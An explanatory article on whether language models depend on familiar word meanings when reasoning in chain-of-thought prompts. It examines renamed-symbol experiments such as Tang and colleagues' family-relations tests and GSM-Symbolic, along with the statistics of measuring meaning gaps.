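# Do language models depend on knowledge of word meanings when they reason symbolically in chain-of-thought prompts?

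## Chain-of-thought prompts, symbolic reasoning and the question that connects them

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers at Google introduced it under that name in January 2022, and it brought large gains on arithmetic and logic problems. Those gains raised a question about what the written steps do. Models often solve a problem about sisters and aunts more accurately than the same problem about relations called r1 and r2, although the logic is identical. Based on this observation, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) hypothesized in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* that models rely mostly on the meanings that words acquire in training, and much less on the rules in the prompt.

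### Language models and written steps

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To produce a reply, the program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Everything the model has written is therefore part of the input for the next token, which is why intermediate steps can affect the answer.

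The probabilities come from pre-training, in which developers adjust the network's numerical weights until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The model learns to associate each word with others ("aunt" with "sister", "mother" and "niece"), and these associations make up the word's learned meaning. In-context learning happens after pre-training, when the model learns a task from a user's prompt without any change to its weights. A few-shot prompt includes a few solved examples, while a zero-shot prompt contains only a question or an instruction.

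An ordinary few-shot prompt pairs questions with answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a written derivation between the two. One of their tasks was to join the last letters of a first name and a surname. For "Amy Brown" the direct answer, with no written steps, is just "yn". With a chain of thought it runs roughly like this:

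> "Amy" ends in "y". "Brown" ends in "n". Put together, that makes "yn".

The prompt contained four worked examples of this sort, using the names of well-known technology executives, followed by a new name. PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, got 7.6% of the names right when the examples showed only answers and about 99% when they also showed the steps. LaMDA 137B, a smaller Google model, rose from 5.8% to 77.5% when the examples gave a chain of thought before the answer, but scored zero when they gave the same reasoning after it.

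In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had already trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" while adding long numbers or executing programs. Wei and colleagues changed only the prompt. A few months later, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples as well. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then prompted it again for its final answer. This raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. With eight worked examples, the model reached 93.0%.

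Wei and colleagues saw gains only in models with around 100 billion weights, and smaller models often did worse with a chain of thought than without one. That threshold has since fallen, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, partly because developers now train models to write chains of thought.

Reasoning models take this training furthest. They write a long chain of thought before answering, whether or not the user asks for one, and developers usually train them to do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its open model R1. DeepSeek had a pre-trained model attempt problems and rewarded attempts with the right final answer in the right format. During training, the replies grew longer and the model began to go back over its own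 work, often after a word such as "wait". This first version's output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek produced the released model through several more rounds of training, using both worked solutions and reinforcement learning. R1 tries several approaches to a problem and checks them, whereas a prompted model typically follows one approach to the end.

### Symbolic reasoning as indifference to names

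Symbolic reasoning means deriving conclusions by rules that depend on the form of expressions and not on what their symbols mean. Algebra is the familiar case: whoever can solve 2x = 6 can solve 2y = 6. This suggests a test. Let P be a problem, f a solver, and r a consistent renaming, which swaps symbols one for one wherever they occur. A solver that goes by form alone satisfies

f(r(P)) = r(f(P)).

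Renaming the problem and then solving it gives the same result as solving it and then renaming the answer. This property is renaming invariance. A deduction that Tang and colleagues use as an illustration shows how it works:

1. Lisa is the sister of Alice.
2. Alice is the mother of Bob.
3. If x is the sister of y, and y is the mother of z, then x is the aunt of z.

The conclusion is that Lisa is the aunt of Bob. Let r replace "sister" with "r1", "mother" with "r2" and "aunt" with "r3". In the renamed problem, Lisa is the r1 of Alice, Alice is the r2 of Bob, and a rule derives r3 from r1 and r2. The solution is that Lisa is the r3 of Bob. Renaming "aunt" in the original conclusion gives the same result, so a symbolic solver solves either both problems or neither.

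A solver that relies on word meanings may solve only the original problem. Anyone who knows what an aunt is can skip line 3 and still answer it correctly, but in the renamed problem line 3 is the only route to r3. The equation also covers misleading renamings. If r swaps "sister" and "mother" throughout, the problem keeps its structure, but the supplied rules (the facts and rules stated in the prompt) contradict what the words ordinarily mean. This may pose a quite different difficulty for a language model, even though it is formally just another renaming.

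Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, divide the vocabulary into interchangeable tokens, such as variable names, and tokens with a fixed identity, such as "and" or "if", and apply r only to the interchangeable ones. They also measure how nearly a model meets the requirement. They give the model N renamed versions of one problem, undo the renaming in each answer, and count the number of different answers that remain, U. The score is 1 − (U − 1)/(N − 1), so ten versions that yield three different answers score about 0.78, and a model whose answers don't depend on the names scores 1. The score measures consistency and not accuracy, because a model that is wrong every time can still score 1.

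The standard design of a language model doesn't guarantee a perfect score, because the network stores a separate learned vector for each token, and "sister" and "r1" start from different vectors. Işık and Li conclude that more varied training data or better prompts cannot fix this, and they build a network whose design guarantees that renaming symbols doesn't affect its reasoning. They are right that data and prompts can't provide a guarantee, but an ordinary network may still come close. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) studied tasks such as predicting what a two-variable program prints, with variable names at test time that never occurred in training. They proved that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learns to handle the unseen names if its training examples are numerous and varied enough.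 The proof concerns a very wide one-layer network in which only the last layer learns, which is far simpler than the network behind a chatbot. They also proved that large transformers fail when the answer is an unseen symbol that the network has to copy. Researchers therefore need to measure how well a given model handles renaming on each task.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) uses "symbolic" in a different sense, calling a problem symbolic if it has a natural, agreed translation into a formal system, as "12 × 4" has in arithmetic. Renaming invariance is a property of the solver, not the problem, so a model can do well on problems that are symbolic in this sense while depending heavily on the words in them.

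### Three claims that need separate evidence

The question of whether models depend on word meanings contains three claims, and people who argue about it often slide from one to another:

1. Models answer more accurately when the words of a problem carry familiar meaning than when arbitrary symbols replace them.
2. Writing a chain of thought helps less when the familiar meaning is gone.
3. Models therefore do not reason symbolically.

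Claim 1 is about the meaning gap, which is accuracy on the meaningful version of a problem minus accuracy on the renamed version. Claim 2 is about the chain-of-thought gain, which is accuracy with a chain of thought minus accuracy with a direct answer on the same problems. The chain-of-thought gain can be the same on both versions even when the meaning gap is large. Suppose a model scores 70% with direct answers and 90% with a chain of thought on family problems, and 50% and 70% on the renamed versions. The meaning gap is 20 points with either method, so the words matter a good deal. The chain-of-thought gain is also 20 points on both versions, so the written steps help just as much without the meaningful words. If direct answers on the family problems were already 88% accurate and the other scores stayed the same, the chain of thought would add only 2 points there, compared with 20 on the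 renamed problems.

Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and found average gains from chain of thought of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, accuracy went from 56.1% to 56.8%. These results do not bear on claim 2 or refute the idea that written steps need meaningful words, because they compare different kinds of task, most of them in ordinary language. Testing claim 2 requires comparing the same task in two vocabularies.

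The gain is also hard to measure because models write out steps even when experimenters want a direct answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. They compared direct answers they only requested with direct answers they forced by starting the reply themselves and cutting it off after a few words. On competition mathematics, a chain of thought raised the score of the commercial model Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced ones. Users can no longer switch reasoning off in the flagship models of three leading developers. Any figure for claim 2 therefore depends on how the experimenters obtained the direct answer. The comparison would be distorted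 further if a model reasoned unprompted more often on one version of a problem than on the other.

Claim 3 is a different kind of step. A solver that satisfied the renaming equation exactly would have no meaning gap, so a real gap shows that a model is not exactly invariant to renaming. But such a model could still use rules. It might apply line 3 of the family problem correctly whenever it keeps the two relations distinct, but mix up r1 and r2 more often than "sister" and "mother". A gap of zero would not prove that a model reasons symbolically either, since puzzles with relations named r1 and r2 may have been common in pre-training. How exact symbolic reasoning must be is partly a philosophical question, and accounts of symbol systems differ on it.

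### Why letter-joining and coin flips left the question open

The symbolic reasoning section of Wei and colleagues' original 2022 paper might seem to answer this question. They asked models to join letters and to track the state of a coin. In the coin task, for example, a coin starts heads up, Phoebe flips it and Osvaldo does not, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. LaMDA 137B's accuracy on the coin task rose from 49.0%, no better than guessing, to 99.6% with a chain of thought. Wei and colleagues described the ability behind such results as "abstract manipulations on unseen symbols".

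Both tasks used familiar words. The letter task drew its names from the thousand most common first names and surnames in census data, so a particular pairing might be new, but each name in it was familiar. In the coin task, the people's names are interchangeable, and replacing Phoebe with Maybelle doesn't change the answer. The rest of the problem is plain English about coins, heads and flipping. Wei and colleagues did not test a version that replaced those words with arbitrary ones, so their results show a gain from chain-of-thought prompting but don't measure how much performance depends on the words' meanings.

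In the letter-joining task, changing the name "Amy Brown" to "Amy Stone" changes the right answer from "yn" to "ye". The interchangeable symbols are the letters, so a proper renaming would shift the whole alphabet. If every letter moves one place on, "Amy Brown" becomes "Bnz Cspxo" and the answer becomes "zo". A model that processes whole names as single tokens does not receive their letters separately. It has to have learned from other text how each name is spelled, so the task is partly a test of stored knowledge. One of LaMDA's mistakes seems to reflect a gap in that knowledge. Given "Daniel Friedman", it followed the steps in the right order but gave the last letter of "Friedman" as "m".

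Wei and colleagues themselves gave another reason for caution. They called these "toy tasks" because the examples in the prompt already laid out the full method and the model had only to repeat it, and they left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'". Kojima and colleagues partly addressed this concern by removing the examples. With the instruction alone, their model's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 57.6% on joining four letters and from 12.8% to 91.4% on four coin flips. (The coin-flip baseline was low largely because of wording. It was 53.8% with a different phrase to elicit the final answer.) The model had no demonstrated method to copy, but the tasks still used ordinary names in ordinary sentences.

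Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) later tested much longer problems in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, giving the original worked examples to GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. Accuracy on coin-tracking stayed high, dropping below 90% only at 31 people, but accuracy on letter-joining fell to the level of direct answers as the lists grew. Small changes to the procedure also lowered accuracy. Averaged over all lengths, the model scored 51% when joining last letters but 27% when joining last vowels, with words from the same pool. Stechly and colleagues took this as evidence that the model was matching patterns and had not learned a general procedure from the examples. They may be right, but these results concern length and procedure. A model could lose its place in a list of twenty, or complete it correctly, whether or not it depended on familiar names.

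## How meaning is removed from a reasoning problem, and what the comparison measures

To find out how much a model relies on word meanings, researchers change a problem's vocabulary but keep its logic the same. They can replace "parent" with the label r1, the string "yufevh" or the word "brother", for example. Each replacement removes a different kind of help, and some add new difficulties.

### One problem in five vocabularies

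One of the 28 family rules in Tang and colleagues' test is that a female parent is a mother. In logical notation, parentOf(x, y) means that x is a parent of y. With two facts and a question added, the rule makes a complete problem:

| Version | Rule | Facts | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | parentOf(x, y) and female(x) imply motherOf(x, y) | parentOf(Laura, Felix); female(Laura) | motherOf(Laura, Felix)? |
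| Neutral labels | r1(x, y) and r2(x) imply r3(x, y) | r1(Laura, Felix); r2(Laura) | r3(Laura, Felix)? |
| Random letters | yufevh(x, y) and ntoea(x) imply nyheg(x, y) | yufevh(Laura, Felix); ntoea(Laura) | nyheg(Laura, Felix)? |
| Invented words | gbaifi(x, y) and pagig(x) imply xebrut(x, y) | gbaifi(Laura, Felix); pagig(Laura) | xebrut(Laura, Felix)? |
| Conflicting words | brotherOf(x, y) and male(x) imply sisterOf(x, y) | brotherOf(Laura, Felix); male(Laura) | sisterOf(Laura, Felix)? |

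The answer is yes every time. (A real test also needs problems with the answer no, or a model could get full marks by always agreeing.)

The meaningful version helps a model in two ways besides giving it the rule. The model can answer from what it already knows about families, as in the aunt problem. The words also help it find the relevant facts in the prompt. Tang and colleagues' prompts contained 28 rules and about 60 facts, and the word "mother" in a question helps the model locate the facts about parents.

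Neutral labels remove both kinds of help, but they still follow a familiar convention, since names like r1 are common in logic textbooks and computer programs. The people's names also remain. If Laura, Claudia and Elena are all r2 while Elias, Fabian and Thomas are not, a model could guess that r2 means female. Tang and colleagues also replaced the people's names with e1, e2 and so on, and found that this made little difference.

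Random letters also remove the convention, but a model may still read a meaning into them. Given the strings in the table, ChatGPT explained the rule to mean that if A is "not outgoing" and is friends with B, then A is jealous of B, though it still reached the right answer. Strings that look like words carry a greater risk of being misread. When Tang and colleagues used word fragments as labels, ChatGPT took "inely" to mean "inner circle" and "atis" to mean "artist". One question asked whether Jonathan was "icers" (uncle) of David. He was, but ChatGPT rejected the statement because David was "not an ice skater".

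The invented words in the table come from *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025), which studies puzzles about number words in unfamiliar languages. The researchers made up a new set of words for each run of an experiment, so an accidental resemblance to a real word could affect only one run.

When the words in a problem conflict with their usual meanings, a model that relies on those meanings will answer wrongly, for example by saying that a male cannot be anyone's sister. A low score on such problems shows that the model failed to set its knowledge aside, whereas a low score with neutral labels shows that it struggled without that knowledge. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drew the same distinction in computer programs.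 One version swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that "+" subtracted. Another replaced the operators with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which few texts contain.

### Three quantities from four accuracies

An experiment on chain of thought needs at least four measurements. Let A(v, m) be a model's accuracy on version v, either meaningful or renamed, with method m, either a direct answer or a chain of thought. Then:

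Gap(m) = A(meaningful, m) − A(renamed, m)

Gain(v) = A(v, chain) − A(v, direct)

Interaction = Gain(meaningful) − Gain(renamed)

Gap is the meaning gap and Gain is the chain-of-thought gain. Rearranging the terms shows that the interaction also equals Gap(chain) − Gap(direct), which is how much the meaning gap grows when the model writes out its steps. These accuracies are invented:

| | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain |
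|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Renamed | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Meaning gap | 10 points | 25 points | Interaction: 15 points |

Only the interaction compares the benefit of writing steps across the two vocabularies. The 25-point gap between vocabularies under chain-of-thought prompts does not by itself show that written steps need meaningful words, because 10 of those points are present without any written steps. The renamed facts may simply be harder for the model to process. The chain-of-thought gain on one version does not show it either, because it involves no change of vocabulary.

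In this example the steps help twice as much when the words are meaningful, though they still help when the words are not. An interaction of zero would show that meaningful words matter equally with either method. A negative interaction would show that writing steps makes up for some of the missing meaning.

The interaction is also the hardest of the three to measure, because it combines the chance errors of four accuracies. If each figure in the table came from a separate set of 100 problems, the interaction's 95% margin of error would be about 18 points either way, so even a 15-point interaction might be due to chance. Using the same problems in all four conditions usually narrows the margin.

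### What else changes along with the words

Renaming the terms in a problem can change more than their meaning, such as how the text splits into tokens. "Parent" may be a single token, while Tang and colleagues found that their random strings often split into single letters. To check whether this mattered, they tested meaningless labels that were each one token. ChatGPT, using a chain of thought, scored 53.2% with these labels, 54.4% with random strings and 57.0% with r labels. There is no sign in these scores that splitting was the main problem, but the evidence is weak because guessing would score about 50% and, with roughly 600 statements to judge, differences this small could be chance.

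Splitting could affect the interaction in particular. The same text can correspond to more than one sequence of tokens. In *Say Anything but This* (2026), models that had to replace certain words in a text sometimes produced a different token sequence that spelled the same word. A model that copies a rare label many times in a chain of thought has many chances to make this error, which can't occur when it only answers yes or no. Written steps might then help less on the renamed version even if meaning played no part.

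Bhattacharya and colleagues dealt with splitting by putting spaces between single-letter symbols, so that each letter became its own token. They built longer words at random from short tokens in the model's vocabulary, leaving out any that contained digits. Splitting was a bigger problem for the rare script that Thimmaiah and colleagues used, and they ran a separate control with single-token symbols.

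Rare strings also lengthen the prompt. In Thimmaiah and colleagues' simplest set of programs, the new script raised the median length from 81 tokens to 142, and in the most complex set from 9,183 to 19,016. Length can greatly affect accuracy. Tang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to work out general rules from examples in one family tree with renamed relations. It got 7.1% of the rules right when it had the whole tree and 67.9% when it had only the relevant facts. Much of its difficulty was therefore in finding the right facts, which meaningful words would have made easier. To control for length, experimenters can choose labels with the same number of tokens as the words they replace, and repeat the comparison on short prompts.

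The size of the meaning gap also depends on how the rules are written. Tang and colleagues wrote them both in logical notation and in English ("If A is parent of B..."). ChatGPT did better with English when the words were meaningful and with logical notation when they were not, so the main results use the better format for each version. On one family tree, with direct answers, the gap is 16.7 points using these formats, 8.8 using logical notation for both versions, and 20.3 using English for both.

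Even the 20.3 may be too high, because the paper's printed English prompts contain an error. The rule for mothers ends in the wrong letter, so a female parent of B counts as the mother of C. A model that knows what a mother is can ignore the error, but with r labels the rule is useless as written. The safest design is to use the same phrasing for both versions, test more than one phrasing, and check that the rules work when followed literally.

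Unfamiliar labels also give a model more to keep track of. In Bhattacharya and colleagues' number puzzles, models did better on average when the puzzle left out the word for an operation such as "plus" than when it used an unfamiliar word for it, probably because the unfamiliar word was hard to tell apart from the number words. Thimmaiah and colleagues first checked that models could read their notation by asking them to match single rules to plain-English descriptions, with five options each time. Most models scored close to 100% in every version. The check rules out simple misreading, but following one rule is much easier than keeping dozens apart over a long program.

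Whether this extra load is a confound is debatable. If "parent" helps only because it is easy to tell from "female", the model still fails the test of renaming invariance, but it isn't using knowledge about families. Replacing the original words with ordinary but irrelevant ones, such as "lamp" for "parent", would help separate the effect of knowing what the words mean from the effect of being able to tell them apart easily.

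Scores near the top or bottom of the scale distort the interaction. If a model gets 95% of the meaningful problems right with direct answers, a chain of thought can add at most 5 points there, and the interaction will probably be negative whatever the steps do. On true-or-false questions, guessing sets the floor at around 50%, and ChatGPT scored not far above that on the renamed family problems.

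Even when scores are away from the extremes, the result can depend on the unit of measurement. In one of Thimmaiah and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had to work out the final values of a program's variables. A chain of thought raised its accuracy from 29% to 75% with the usual symbols and from 12% to 56% with the rare script. In percentage points, the gain was slightly larger with the usual symbols (46 against 44), an interaction of 2 points. But the chain of thought multiplied the odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, by about 7 with the usual symbols and about 9 with the rare script, so by this measure it helped more with the rare script. An interaction that changes sign with the unit is poor evidence for either side. GPT-4o-mini's result was clearer, with gains of 52 points for the usual symbols and 30 for the rare script, because the chain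 of thought helped more with the usual symbols on either measure. Experimenters can reduce the problem by adjusting the difficulty until all four scores fall in the middle of the range.

Finally, a model may recognise a well-known problem despite its new names and recall the solution, which would make the meaning gap too small. This possibility also complicates the study of renamed planning puzzles. If the model has memorised only the original wording, the gap would be too large, because renaming removes the remembered answer along with the meaning. Newly generated problems avoid both errors. Researchers can also change the details of a published problem but keep its ordinary language, which shows whether the model had memorised it.

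### GSM-Symbolic changes the details and keeps the meaning

The best-known test of that kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025), although its name suggests a different kind. The study, which came from Apple and first appeared in October 2024, took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, turned each into a template, and generated 50 new questions from each template. In one original question, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total number of toys to 62, and the task is to find how many balls were in the tube. The template can change Sophie's name, turn the nephew into a cousin or brother, and replace the numbers.

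Everything else stays in plain English. Solving the problem still requires understanding what it means for a purchase to bring a total up to some number, and the model can still use what it has learned about toys and shopping. Changing "Sophie" to another name is a true renaming, but a very limited one. Changing 31 to 70 is not a renaming, because the numerals keep their usual meaning and the model has to calculate a new answer. A model that had memorised the original question and its answer, 14, would get the new questions wrong, but these questions do not test how well a model reasons without learned meaning.

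Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models with chain-of-thought prompts. Most did worse on the new questions, by between 0.3 points for GPT-4o and 9.2 for an early Mistral model. The researchers suggested that GSM8K questions had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised that models imitate reasoning steps from training and do not reason logically.

Changing only the names did not lower the average score of Google's Gemma2-9b-it. It scored 87.0% on the original questions, 88.6% on average with new names, 83.1% with new numbers and 79.1% with both. Its score with new names still varied by about 2 points from one set of 100 questions to the next. The model always picked its most likely token, so random sampling can't explain this variation, and the names must have affected some answers.

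The evidence for the drop is weaker than it first appeared. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty, and found a statistically significant change in only 8. Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to stay close to the original range. In the toy question, for example, the template draws the total from 100 to 500, while the original total was 62.

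To allow for this, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. This sum rises by about one for each digit a number gains. The toy question scores 5.1 originally and about 7.8 when its numbers are 70, 45, 60 and a total of 300. When the analysis included this measure, the new questions no longer had a significant effect in 4 of the 8 models.

Their further tests pointed to different weaknesses in different models. The drop disappeared for Microsoft's phi-2 when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. It disappeared for Google's gemma-2b when the worked examples listed the given quantities under a heading before solving the problem, which suggests that the model had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. There were only two models for which the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. A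 statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that there was no drop, and all 20 models were older and had under 30 billion weights. Even so, the study weakens the case for using GSM-Symbolic as general evidence that models cannot reason.

In a second part of their study, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that should make no difference to the answer, which produced far larger drops, of up to 65 points. For example, a question about how many kiwis Oliver picks over three days mentions that five of Sunday's "were a bit smaller than average", and several models subtracted the five. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated this test in March 2026 on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the original questions, so the new test used clauses written by Claude, and the drops were close to the original ones. GPT-5.5 then classified 117 of the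 945 clauses as truly irrelevant. On those, the drop was at most 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The sample is small, and a second model applied a looser standard of relevance, but the drop also disappeared on the clauses that model selected. Most of the errors seem to have come from the ordinary assumption that a speaker has a reason for mentioning a detail such as the kiwis' size.

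## When stored knowledge supplies the answer: the family-relations experiments

In family-relations experiments published in May 2023, Tang and colleagues removed the ordinary meaning that GSM-Symbolic kept in its problems. These experiments are the main source for the view that models' written reasoning depends on familiar words. The researchers tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and the weaker ChatGPT. Both models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the controls still help to explain where a meaning gap comes from.

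### The trees and the three tasks

The family data, called Symbolic Tree, goes back to *Ontology Reasoning with Deep Neural Networks* (2018), in which Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz trained a network to apply one fixed set of rules to different sets of facts. Tang and colleagues used ten trees of 26 people each. The prompt lists each person's gender and who is whose parent, and 28 rules define the other relations, from mother to second cousin. Every rule is written only in terms of parents and gender, so some are long. The rule for second cousins, for example, needs a chain of six parent links.

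Each tree comes with 300 true statements and 300 false ones. To make a false statement, the researchers took a true one and replaced one of its two people with another chosen at random. Any statement that does not follow from the facts counts as false.

One statement to judge is that Tobias is a boy cousin of David. In that tree, Thomas is the father of Nina and Patrick. Nina is Tobias's mother, Patrick is Alina's father, and Alina is David's mother. Tobias is therefore a cousin of David's mother and not of David, so the statement is false. In the renamed version the statement is r19(Tobias, David), and the rule for it reads:

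r3(B, A) and r3(C, B) and r3(C, D) and r3(D, E) and r1(A) imply r19(A, E)

In the deduction task, the model judges statements like this one. In the induction task, it sees the facts together with all the examples of one relation, such as every aunt in the tree, and has to work out the rule by filling in a template with the direction of each parent link and the gender. In the abduction task, it gets a true statement and has to pick the rule and the facts that prove it from numbered lists. Abduction usually means finding the best explanation of an observation, but here it means citing a proof. An answer scores only if it matches a correct proof exactly.

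For comparison, the researchers ran conventional logic programs on the same problems. A program that searches for paths between two people scored 100% on deduction and abduction. A program that generates and ranks candidate rules scored 57.1% on induction, probably because several rules can fit the facts of a small family tree and only one of them counts as correct.

These are the models' average scores, in percent. "Instruction" means that the prompt added "Let's think step by step", and "examples" means that it included solved problems with a chain of thought:

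| Task and model | Meaningful: direct | Instruction | Examples | Renamed: direct | Instruction | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction, GPT-4 | 79.2 | 86.2 | 91.1 | 68.8 | 71.1 | 67.6 |
| Deduction, ChatGPT | 66.1 | 65.5 | 67.1 | 52.6 | 55.7 | 54.8 |
| Induction, GPT-4 | 52.5 | 53.9 | – | 9.3 | 8.9 | – |
| Induction, ChatGPT | 36.4 | 32.2 | – | 6.1 | 7.9 | – |
| Abduction, GPT-4 | 27.3 | 33.4 | 69.2 | 25.0 | 31.2 | 44.2 |
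| Abduction, ChatGPT | 2.9 | 3.4 | 21.8 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 18.2 |

Meaningful words made the most difference in induction. GPT-4 did nearly as well as the logic program when the relations had meaningful names, but almost never found the rule when they were renamed. The scores with renamed relations are no better than guessing. A rule with a single parent link has only four possible fillings, and filling in every blank at random would get about 9% of the 28 rules right. In abduction, GPT-4's direct answers were almost as good with r labels as with words.

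### Whether the written steps needed the words

When the words were meaningful, solved examples with a chain of thought raised GPT-4's deduction score 11.9 points above the direct score (79.2% to 91.1%). With r labels, they lowered it by 1.2 points (68.8% to 67.6%). The 13.1-point difference between these effects is the strongest evidence in the paper that written steps depend on meaning. It is too large to be a chance result, even if GPT-4 had judged only the 600 statements of a single tree.

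The same calculation gives very different results for the other model, the other prompt and the other task:

| Interaction, in points | Instruction only | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction, GPT-4 | +4.7 | +13.1 |
| Deduction, ChatGPT | −3.7 | −1.2 |
| Abduction, GPT-4 | −0.1 | +22.7 |
| Abduction, ChatGPT | −2.9 | +2.2 |

ChatGPT shows no sign of the pattern in deduction. Written steps helped it slightly more with r labels than with words, but its scores with r labels were so close to guessing that the comparison is of little use. Its +2.2 in abduction is doubtful too. The appendix's scores for each tree average 9.8% in both versions with examples, about half the figures in the main results, and would make the interaction −1.5. Tang and colleagues write in their discussion that step-by-step prompting helps on symbolic problems and hurts on meaningful ones. That describes ChatGPT, but GPT-4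 gained more from such prompting in the meaningful version of the deduction task.

GPT-4's abduction results count against the strongest form of the claim, that a chain of thought is useless without meaningful words. With examples, its score on renamed problems rose 19.2 points, from 25.0% to 44.2%. Abduction is also harder than deduction to pass by recall, because the model has to name the rule and the facts. The score on the meaningful version rose 41.9 points, so the examples still helped much more when the words had meaning.

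Much of that difference may come from the examples. The direct prompts contained no solved problems, so the example prompts differ from them in two ways. They show the model how to solve such problems, and they lead it to write out its steps. Using the step-by-step instruction alone changes only the second, and GPT-4's interaction then falls from 13.1 to 4.7 points in deduction and from 22.7 to almost nothing in abduction. This comparison is still imperfect because the direct prompts only asked for an immediate answer, and the researchers suspected that ChatGPT sometimes reasoned step by step without being told to.

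The examples also varied in quality. The researchers wrote the abduction examples by hand, but had a model write the deduction examples and did not remove its mistakes. Two of the five renamed deduction examples rely on facts that are not in the prompt. One states that Amelie is r3 (parent) of Thomas, when they are brother and sister, and still reaches the right answer. This careless reasoning may be part of the reason GPT-4 gained nothing from the renamed examples. The model probably wrote better examples for the meaningful version, given its higher scores there. If so, the 13.1 points partly measure the quality of the examples.

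Tang and colleagues compared three kinds of example, using ChatGPT on one renamed tree. The model scored 55.6% with the unfiltered examples, 53.6% with a set from which the researchers had tried to remove mistakes, and 40.7% with handwritten ones. They concluded that the varied, machine-written examples suited the model better. But the filtered set still contained invented facts, and the handwritten examples in the paper all end in "True", so the test doesn't show whether good examples would have helped.

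Phrasing is another uncertainty, because the main scores use a different format for each version. When ChatGPT received both versions in the same notation, the interaction for the instruction was −3.0 points in logic notation and −7.1 in English. There are no corresponding figures for GPT-4, the model whose results support the thesis.

Meaningful words alone are evidently not enough to make written steps useful. Tang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on two sets of common-sense questions, where chains of thought should help most if they work mainly by linking familiar meanings. On CommonsenseQA, which asks multiple-choice questions about everyday life, ChatGPT scored 71.9% without examples, about 70% with 8 or 16 solved examples, and 46.4% when the examples gave an explanation before the answer. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, giving explanations before the answers in the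 examples made almost no difference.

### Recalling the rule instead of reading it

Tang and colleagues tested whether the models used the supplied rules at all by deleting them from the prompt, leaving only the facts about parents and gender in ordinary words. On deduction, GPT-4 scored 90.4% without the rules and 90.0% with them, while ChatGPT scored 70.1% without them and 71.8% with them. These figures seem to come from one family tree, because ChatGPT's scores match those of the first tree and not the averages.

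For induction, the researchers deleted the facts instead. Given only the name of a relation and a template, GPT-4 still got 10 of the 28 rules right, compared with 15 when it also had the facts. With all the facts but r labels in place of words, it got only 6, fewer than it got with the relation names and no facts.

With r labels, nobody could answer after such a deletion, since r19 means nothing without its rule. A solver has to go through these steps to judge whether Tobias is r19 of David:

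1. Find the one rule out of 28 that ends in r19.
2. Match the letters in the rule to people, so that A is Tobias and E is David.
3. Search the facts for the chain of r3 links that the rule requires: Tobias's parents, their parents, those people's other children, and finally David.
4. Check that Tobias is r1.

A model that knows what a cousin is can skip the first two steps, because it learned the rule in pre-training and can recall it from the word "cousin" alone. The family is invented, so the model still has to search the facts in the prompt to find out who Tobias's grandparents are.

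The search can be hard even with familiar words. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and two models without its training in long reasoning, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on family trees with ordinary relation names. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with penalties for both missed and false relations. With 10 or 20 people, R1 scored as high as 0.9 at finding aunts and grandsons but only slightly above 0.3 on paternal great-aunts. With 40 people, all three models scored zero on all three relations. The models surely knew what an aunt is, but knowing the rule was not enough to find the aunts among 40 people.

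In Tang and colleagues' test, however, a model can often skip part of the search. One of the statements is that Jonathan is the aunt of Thomas, which is false whatever the tree looks like. All 28 relations fix the gender of the first person. If the researchers made false statements by replacing the first person as often as the second, about a quarter of those statements have a first person of the wrong gender. A model that rejected those and accepted everything else would score about 62%. ChatGPT's direct answers did not do much better, at 66.1%. GPT-4 scored 91.1%, far more than this shortcut could achieve, so it must have traced relations through the tree.

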